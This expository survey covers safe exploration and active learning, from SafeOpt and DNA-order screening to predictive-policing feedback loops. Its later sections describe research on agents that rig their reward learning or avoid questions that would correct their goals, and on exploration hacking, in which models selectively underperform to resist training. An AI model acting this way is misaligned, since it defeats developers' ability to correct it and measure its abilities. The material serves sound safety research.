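SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, searches for the best setting while staying within a limit. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the user knows at least one safe setting and the fastest rate $L$ at which the outcome can change from one setting to another. In their version the outcome must stay above a threshold, but the same reasoning works for a temperature limit. If the temperature at a setting $x$ is at most $u(x)$, then another setting $x'$ at distance $d(x, x')$ is safe whenever

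$$u(x) + L\,d(x, x') \le 100.$$

Suppose a reactor must not exceed 100 degrees. It reaches at most 80 degrees at a heater power of 50, and each extra unit of power adds at most 2 degrees, so every power up to 60 is safe. If a test at 60 shows that the temperature there is at most 90, the safe region extends to 65. If the upper bound at 65 is then 96, the region extends to 67. The steps become smaller as the temperature approaches the limit.

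Each round of SafeOpt has four steps.

1. Work out which settings are safe.
2. Among these, find the ones that might be the best.
3. Also find the ones whose measurement might show that further settings are safe.
4. Test the most uncertain setting from either group.

Step 3 is needed because settings at the edge of the safe region often perform poorly. In simulations on 100 random functions, a simpler rule that always tested the most promising safe setting did worse on average, because it sometimes didn't test the edge and got stuck.

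Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every query is safe and the learner eventually finds a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can safely reach, which may not be the best overall. If the ideal power is 90 but everything between 70 and 80 overheats the reactor, no sequence of safe steps from below 70 leads there. The learner could explore beyond the gap only if its starting set included a setting there that was already known to be safe.

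Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on existing data, including film ratings from 943 people, where recommending a film the person had rated below the overall average counted as unsafe. For someone who began with *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, while an ordinary optimiser's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was not. They also used records of 351 spinal stimulations in injured rats, where a weak muscle response counted as unsafe. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings, while the ordinary optimiser soon chose an unsafe one. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the same algorithm to the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft, starting from a controller known to be safe.

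### When the assumptions are false

SafeOpt's guarantee requires a safe starting point, a correct limit on the rate of change, and confidence intervals that contain the true function everywhere. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a margin of $\beta_t$ standard deviations, where

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{2 \ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta} \det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} K_t\right)\right)}.$$

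$R$ limits the size of the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and $K_t$ contains the model's covariances between the settings measured so far. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm, which is larger for functions that are tall or change rapidly. The margin is always at least $B$ standard deviations. With $B = 10$, a recipe with a predicted peak of 90 degrees would pass only if its standard deviation were below 1.

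Margins this wide can stop exploration altogether, so published implementations have used a fixed margin of two, three or four standard deviations. The rule in the reactor example is one of these shortcuts. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function from random safe starting points and counted the runs that broke the limit at least once.

| Margin | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
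|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| The formula, with the true norm and $\delta = 1\%$ | 0 |
| The formula, with the norm set to a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |

More than a quarter of the runs with the usual shortcut were unsafe, even though the simulated function was of the type the model assumed. In a separate test on 100 functions, the two-deviation band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of datasets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the shortcut can work well on one machine and fail most of the time on another.

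The formula is safe only if $B$ is high enough, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a value for it from realistic knowledge about a machine. Guessing a very high value isn't a solution, because the learner may then never leave its starting region. They propose an alternative called LoSBO, which uses only the maximum rate of change $L$ and the maximum measurement error $E$. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, it treats $x'$ as safe if

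$$y + E + L\,d(x, x') \le 100.$$

With a reading of 90, an error of at most 1 degree and a rise of at most 2 degrees per unit of power, every setting within 4.5 units of the tested one is safe. The Gaussian process only chooses among these safe settings, so if $L$ and $E$ are correct, a bad model wastes queries but never breaks the limit. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, but it explored well in the team's experiments.

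Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that $L$ and $E$ are unknown too, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods that depend on a norm bound in practice. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles many kinds of noise but still assumes the norm is known.

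LoSBO's assumption is easier to use for many machines, because an engineer can often calculate how quickly a heater can warm a vessel. It is less helpful for a chemical reaction that can run away, because a small change in the recipe might raise the temperature by hundreds of degrees.

Limiting harm is also harder when the true function is outside the class that the model can represent. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) widens its confidence intervals as measurements accumulate, to allow for a gap of known maximum size between the true function and the closest one in the class. Its theorem limits how much performance the learner loses along the way but doesn't guarantee that each query is safe. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses safety, but if the model is too simple, its guarantee applies only to the model's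 best approximation of the system, so the real system could still fail.

### Asking about imagined situations

A person can often recognise a dangerous situation from a description or a picture, so the learner doesn't have to enter it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method based on this idea, called ReQueST. ReQueST trains a simulator on recorded behaviour and uses it to make up short sequences of events. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system trains a reward model to predict these labels. An agent starts to act only after this training, by planning for the highest predicted reward.

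ReQueST chooses each imagined sequence $\tau$ by solving

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \left[ J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau) \right].$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the sequence according to the simulator, so a higher $\lambda$ gives more realistic queries. $J$ is an acquisition function, and ReQueST makes one query with each of four versions:

- disagreement among several reward models;
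- high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good;
- low predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour;
- distance from the sequences already labelled.

The high-reward queries also show people what the agent would try to do, so they can correct the reward model before anyone deploys the agent.

In the main safety test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started in the corner near the goal during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods could query only positions the agent had visited in training. They learned about none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

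The test made it essential to ask about places the agent hadn't been, and this result shows the value of doing so. To measure the value of choosing the questions, Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with asking about random samples from the simulator. ReQueST did significantly better in a car-racing game and learned faster on the map and in a digit-recognition task. In all these tests, a program that knew the true rewards stood in for the person, and each result came from three runs.

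The simulator limits how safe the method can be. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random behaviour, which may itself lead the agent into unsafe states. They note that people can reuse the simulator for many later tasks, or train it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures. But a simulator trained only on safe demonstrations may be unable to produce a realistic accident.

The tests partly avoided this difficulty. A position on the map is two coordinates, so ReQueST could ask about the trap without having learned how to get there. In the digit task, the learner trained only on the digits 5 to 9 and was tested on 0 to 4, but the image generator had already learned from all ten. In the racing game, where each situation was an image, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by keeping the queries realistic. Unrealistic queries may cause the same confusion as Lang and Baum's blur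 between a 5 and a 7.

The method also relies on the person knowing what is dangerous. Most people can tell that a car is about to leave the road, but even an expert chemist may not know whether an untested mixture will explode.

### Asking for help before an irreversible step

A learner that is already at work can't always stop to make up questions, but it may be able to call someone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that receives a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu(x_t, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product over all $T$ rounds,

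$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, a_t),$$

which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Most learning theory adds up payoffs instead, so a learner can make up for a bad round later. With a product, one zero is final. Small risks also accumulate. A learner that is safe 99.9% of the time in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000.

The paper first shows that, in general, a learner either keeps asking for help in a fixed share of rounds, however long it runs, or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a rule from a class that a learner could master when mistakes are recoverable, and if lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, the learner can reduce the share of rounds in which it asks towards zero while its performance approaches the mentor's. It asks for help when it is about to do something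 that the mentor hasn't done in a similar enough situation.

This result depends on similarity much as SafeOpt depends on a limited rate of change. It may also take a long time to become useful. Two features with ten distinguishable levels each give 100 kinds of situation to ask about, and six such features give a million. The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts. The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so a learner with a reckless mentor can be reckless too.

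*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends the positive result to cases where each action affects which situations come next. This is closer to laboratory work, where using up a sample or contaminating an instrument changes what the learner can do afterwards.

### Limits that the learner can't change

All of these methods can fail if the learner misjudges which situations are dangerous or unfamiliar. Laboratories therefore also need limits that work even when the learner is wrong, such as the pressure cut-off on the fuel-injection system.

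The simplest safeguard is a fixed menu of permitted experiments. The first Robot Scientist had one, and the worst it could do by choosing badly from it was waste an expensive nutrient. A menu has to limit combinations as well as ingredients, because two harmless chemicals can be dangerous together. Its limits also have to address safety, which the validation schema in GPT-5's protein campaign did not.

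A menu of permitted experiments can make some questions unanswerable, as the shortage of suitable nutrients did for the Robot Scientist. Whoever writes the menu can check for this in advance by looking for pairs of hypotheses that no permitted experiment distinguishes, then decide whether adding an experiment, perhaps under closer supervision, is worth the risk.

Human review is more flexible. In the Chalmers yeast project, people checked every proposed experiment for safety before the robots ran it. But robots can outpace reviewers. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed 20 hours to review PoLARIS's 120 experiments, which took 12 hours to run.

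Reviewers can save time by approving experiments in batches, but the learner has fewer chances to use its results to choose later queries. To find a threshold among 300 sorted points, a learner needs nine queries if reviewers approve them one at a time. It needs 18 with three rounds of approval, 33 with two, and all 300 with only one. Three or four reviews may therefore be a good compromise when experiments are cheap. Reviewers can also approve a range of settings and let the learner choose freely within it, if they know the whole range is safe.

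In a biology laboratory, a customer or a learner might also order DNA that encodes a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. Many DNA suppliers compare orders with lists of known threats and check who is buying. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told institutions with government research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. It applied to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and this minimum was scheduled to drop to 50 in October 2026. An executive order of May 2025 instructed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

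Matching orders against known threats works less well when software can redesign the threat. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI programs to redesign 72 proteins of concern and found that suppliers' screening software couldn't reliably detect the new versions. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers ran the test entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the missed proteins would be harmful.

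A 3% miss rate is more serious if someone can keep trying. If they submit 50 different versions of an order and the screen's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 78%. Suppliers can reduce this risk by investigating repeated refusals, preferably together with other suppliers. An automated learner needs particular care because it may learn to design orders that the screen misses if it treats a refusal as one more failed experiment.

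Screening also delays harmless research. If one order in 10,000 is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 2% of the rest, an expert has to review about 200 harmless orders for every dangerous one. A short review only delays the learner, but a permanent refusal leaves a gap in the data, usually close to the boundary between safe and dangerous, where the model most needs to be accurate. Laboratories should therefore record refused queries along with completed ones, so that later users know which of the model's predictions nobody was allowed to test.

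## When the learner's choices steer its own training

A query can harm the learner even if it harms nobody else, because the answer becomes training data. Each choice therefore affects the learner's later predictions and, in some systems, its later objective. A passive learner avoids this problem because someone else picks its examples. In the mildest form, the learner has no incentive to skew its own training, and the problem arises only because it learns from records it helped create.

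### Patrols and the crimes they find

Los Angeles and other American cities have used a program called PredPol to decide where to send police. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study what happens when such a program learns from the crimes that its own patrols discover. More patrols in an area lead to more recorded crimes there, which leads the program to send even more patrols.

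They model this with an urn in which each red ball represents a recorded crime in area A and each black ball represents one in area B.

1. Each day, draw a ball at random and send the patrol to the matching area.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. This happens with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A and $\lambda_B$ in area B.

The share of red balls is the program's estimate of A's share of all crime. The program counts crimes but not the patrols that found nothing, so it can't distinguish a dangerous area from a heavily patrolled one.

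If both areas have the same crime rate, the red share settles at a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls, rather than at the correct value of one half. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal and the urn started with those numbers, the first area's share would probably settle between 59% and 65%, so the old imbalance would last indefinitely.

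If the rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. This happens even with rates of 10% and 11%, where a fair split would be 48% to 52%, but it takes a very long time. By a rough calculation, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour needs more than three trillion recorded crimes before the safer area's share falls to a tenth. With rates of 10% and 20%, it needs about 9,000. For areas with similar rates, the lasting effect of old records is therefore the more realistic danger.

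Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the patrols go, so including them weakens the feedback loop. For the two Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. In simulations that used only discovered crimes and gradually dropped old records, the urn model's allocation moved towards 100% for that area. Their formula gives a limit of about 60% when reported crimes have equal weight. That removes most of the error, but it assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate.

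To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the discovered crimes. Suppose patrols go to A with probability $p$. The program keeps each record from A with probability $1-p$ and each record from B with probability $p$. New records then enter the data at rates of

$$p(1-p)\lambda_A \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)p\,\lambda_B,$$

which are in the same proportion as the true crime rates. Weighting each record by one over the probability of a patrol, as Beygelzimer and colleagues do for labels, has the same effect without discarding anything. With equal crime rates and 90% of patrols in one area, the filter discards 82% of the records.

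The filter changes only PredPol's input, so a police department could use it without altering the program. In simulated years of policing, PredPol's estimates varied wildly without the filter. With it, they were still noisy but stayed around the right proportion. The filter can't correct records that are already biased. If officers in one area make arrests for things that officers in the other overlook, the program will learn the difference in arrests. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered crimes don't reflect true crime rates.

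### An agent that picks its teacher

Errors bring no reward in the urn example or for the learner whose cut-off got stuck because of sampling bias. The problem is more serious when a learner scores higher for reaching some conclusions than others, which can happen when a program has to learn its own goal.

Developers often find it hard to write down exactly what they want, so they have the program learn a reward function from people's answers. This function gives each outcome a score. The program usually finishes learning the function before trying to maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that does both at once.

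Suppose an agent is unsure whether it should pursue an easy goal, worth 10 points, or a hard one, worth 2, and the odds are even. It may ask one of two teachers and will adopt whichever goal the teacher names. The truthful teacher names the right goal. The one-answer teacher says "easy" every time. The agent knows this about both of them, and its expected rewards are

$$\text{truthful teacher: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 = 6, \qquad \text{one-answer teacher: } 10.$$

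So the agent asks the one-answer teacher. Its calculations are correct, but the rule it follows is faulty because it scores the agent on the goal it ends up with instead of the goal it ought to have had.

The agent would even give up reward to get the answer it prefers. If consulting the one-answer teacher carried a 3-point penalty, the agent would still expect 7 points from that choice, compared with 6 from asking the truthful teacher. Yet judged by either goal alone, it would do 3 points better by asking the truthful teacher. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

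### Riggable and influenceable learning

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. To state this exactly, let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The average reward function after $h$ is

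$$e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R.$$

The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, both at the start and from any later point. The example fails this test. Asking the truthful teacher leads on average to an even mixture of the two goals, while asking the one-answer teacher always leads to the easy one.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not change:

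$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The history appears only as evidence about $\mu$. Otherwise, the process is influenceable.

With an uninfluenceable process, the agent in the example would treat a teacher's answer as evidence. An answer of "easy" from a teacher who always says it provides no evidence, so the odds would stay even. If work on one goal earns nothing towards the other, the agent's best option would then be to pursue the easy goal, for an expected reward of $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 5$. Asking the truthful teacher would still give an expected reward of 6, so the agent would do that, and the extra point is the ordinary value of information.

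Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reason is that a rational learner can't expect its beliefs to move in a known direction, which is the rule Akke and colleagues used to test language models. This rule holds for beliefs about $\mu$ whatever the agent plans to do, so the average reward function is the same under every policy.

The converse is only partly true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the counterpart may define the right goal in a strange way. In one of the paper's examples, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the two parents' answers are independent. The counterpart has to include goals that nobody would choose, such as one and a half times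 the banker's reward minus half of the doctor's.

An agent can therefore still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can press a button that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. The process is unriggable because "white wins" and "black wins" each have a 50% chance of becoming the goal, whether or not the agent presses the button. The agent still presses it, because it will then get whichever goal it can reach by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

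### Questions the agent avoids

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks and gives each goal half weight if it asks neither.

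The researchers took the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own measure | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker" and father says "doctor", as the agent knows | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
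| Both say "doctor", as the agent knows | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row has the clearest lesson for active learning. An agent that can predict an unwelcome answer has a reason not to ask, so it avoids the question that would correct its goal. The process in the third row is unriggable, yet the standard agent earns only half as much as the counterfactual agent by the mother's measure, because it asks whichever parent is nearer.

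The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers fix a default policy and define the right goal as whatever the process would have concluded under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever goal is in the envelope in an hour can write its own. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent is instead told to maximise the goal that would have been there had nobody switched it on.

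This protection rules out useful correction as well as harmful interference. If people can change the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, because the agent's actions can affect what those people do. To avoid that, designers have to settle in advance what counts as a parent, a question and an answer. But developers often keep people involved because they expect to discover mistakes only after the agent starts work. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could keep some of the flexibility to make such corrections.

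### Programs that change the data they learn from

A learner can also improve its score by changing the world that its data come from. For example, a news service may judge its recommendation program by how accurately it predicts clicks. The program can become more accurate by learning about readers, but also by making their interests more predictable or driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a program's behaviour causes in its own inputs. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

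The researchers wanted to know when a program learns to exploit a shift that its designers didn't intend it to use. In one test, an agent plays a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to its score in the current round but subtracts one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −0.5. They trained the agents to count only the current round, so an agent that behaved as intended would defect.

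With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward in each round had not changed. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores, so the outer loop copied them. Similarly, in a prediction task, some programs learned to make a worse prediction now because it made a later target easier to predict.

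An outer loop isn't always necessary. Q-learning, another common method, led the agent to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its records contained many rounds in which it had cooperated twice in a row and few in which it had defected after cooperating. As a result, it overestimated the value of cooperating in the current round. This is a feedback loop like the one in policing, and it undid the designers' attempt to make the agent ignore the future.

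Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the agents through copies of the environment, so that a different agent benefited from each cooperative move. Rotation brought undesirable behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests. But with ten agents and copying after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Only recommenders that were more than 60% accurate showed the extra change. Rotation didn't work here. These simulated worlds are very simple, and the researchers built in the means of changing the data, so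 the results don't measure how often real recommenders do this. They show that a different training method can change what a program pursues, even when its official score stays the same.

Developers could create a similar outer loop for an active learner by tuning its acquisition function to maximise accuracy on the data it collects. This tuning would favour functions that collect easy examples. A separate random test set would expose the problem, unless the learner had also changed the people in that set.

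### Models that explore selectively

In reinforcement learning, a language model tries different responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can therefore reinforce only the responses the model tries. In a run of 1,000 attempts, a successful approach that the model uses once in 100 attempts will almost certainly appear, but one it uses once in 100,000 attempts has a 99% chance of never appearing.

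A model that knew this could explore selectively to influence what it learns. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They trained language models to underperform selectively, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring out the abilities they were holding back. The models successfully resisted in tests involving biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on related tasks.

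The researchers had trained these models to resist, so this part of the work shows that resistance can succeed but not that models develop it by themselves. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they know enough about their training, and that they did so more often when they picked up this information indirectly from their environment. Thinking about a strategy is easier than carrying it out consistently over a long training run. Jang and colleagues describe exploration hacking only as a possible failure in sufficiently capable models.

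A low score after training is hard for developers to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may never have tried the responses that would have revealed it. Comparing the score with a random baseline doesn't distinguish these cases, since random text almost never solves a difficult task. Examples of good solutions from people or another model would help, because they don't depend on the model's own exploration.

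### A scientist without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to avoid these incentives by separating understanding the world from pursuing goals. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits its actions to answering questions with probabilities.

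The system has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data and gives each one a probability, favouring simple theories that fit well. An inference machine then uses all these theories to estimate the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$. The system treats a written claim as evidence that someone made the claim, and works out separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let it learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

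In science, the system would choose experiments by their expected information gain about the theories, much as BALD chooses which labels to request. There are too many possible experiments to score each one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator that proposes informative experiments more often. A neural network trained on imaginary results would supply the scores.

1. An early version of the generator proposes an experiment $x$.
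2. The system draws a theory $\theta$ at random, according to the theories' current probabilities.
3. It draws a result $y$ that the theory predicts for this experiment.
4. It calculates how much more likely the result is under this theory than under all the theories together:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid \theta, x)}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose two theories are equally likely. One gives a yeast culture a 90% chance of growing and the other gives it 10%, so the overall chance is 50%. If the system draws the first theory and then draws growth as the outcome, the score is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If it draws the first theory and no growth, the score is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. Over many draws, the average score approaches the expected information gain, 0.53 bits.

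A separate check, using the same system, would estimate the probability that each chosen experiment causes harm and reject those above a set threshold. People would carry out or simulate the remaining experiments and add the results to the data.

### Is choosing an experiment already an action?

An experiment changes the world, and its result changes what the system learns next. A system that chooses experiments therefore looks like an agent, even if someone else carries them out. Bengio and colleagues discuss a general version of this objection. People act on a question-answering system's answers, so a system with the goal of long-term accuracy could give answers that made the world more predictable. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. If forecasting a bank's failure would start a run on the bank, and forecasting its survival would prevent one, either forecast would be accurate once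 published, and the system could choose between them.

They reply that the system trains on a fixed dataset and improves its score only by changing its own parameters, so causing an event doesn't raise its score. They also argue that each consistent question has a single correct probability, so the system can't pick an answer for its effects. For predictions that might affect the outcome, they say users can ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, much as the agent in the envelope example has to consider a world in which nobody switched it on. They add that the system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry out a plan over many answers.

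Experiments need a further safeguard, because tampering with an instrument might look like an easy way to gain information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and have the system reason as if its own computations were outside the world it is studying. Forcing an outcome would also score poorly, because the score measures information about theories. For example, a laboratory unsure whether a culture will survive the week could settle the question by poisoning the culture, but this would reveal little about which theory of its growth is right.

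These replies are more convincing for a single prediction than for a long series of experiments, because the data are fixed only until the next results arrive, and the system has helped to choose the experiments that produce them. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent. In their research cycle, people approve experiments before they are run, but those running a fast laboratory would be tempted to automate the approval. Removing goals also doesn't prevent the kind of error in the policing model, because the system's theories still have to take into account how the data were collected.

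The 2025 paper is a research plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, adds a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in the training rewards. The proof relies on assumptions about how training proceeds and on an argument that dangerous predictors are rare among possible predictors. It also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not its use as part of an agent.

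That exception matters for automated laboratories. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, says in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searches and tool use, and a guardrail would withhold risky answers. Introducing an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be so technically solid in practice, and warn that it may arrive too late to matter. If a laboratory connected the predictor to robots, the system's safety would depend on the surrounding code and the limits on permitted experiments, as well as the predictor's lack of goals.
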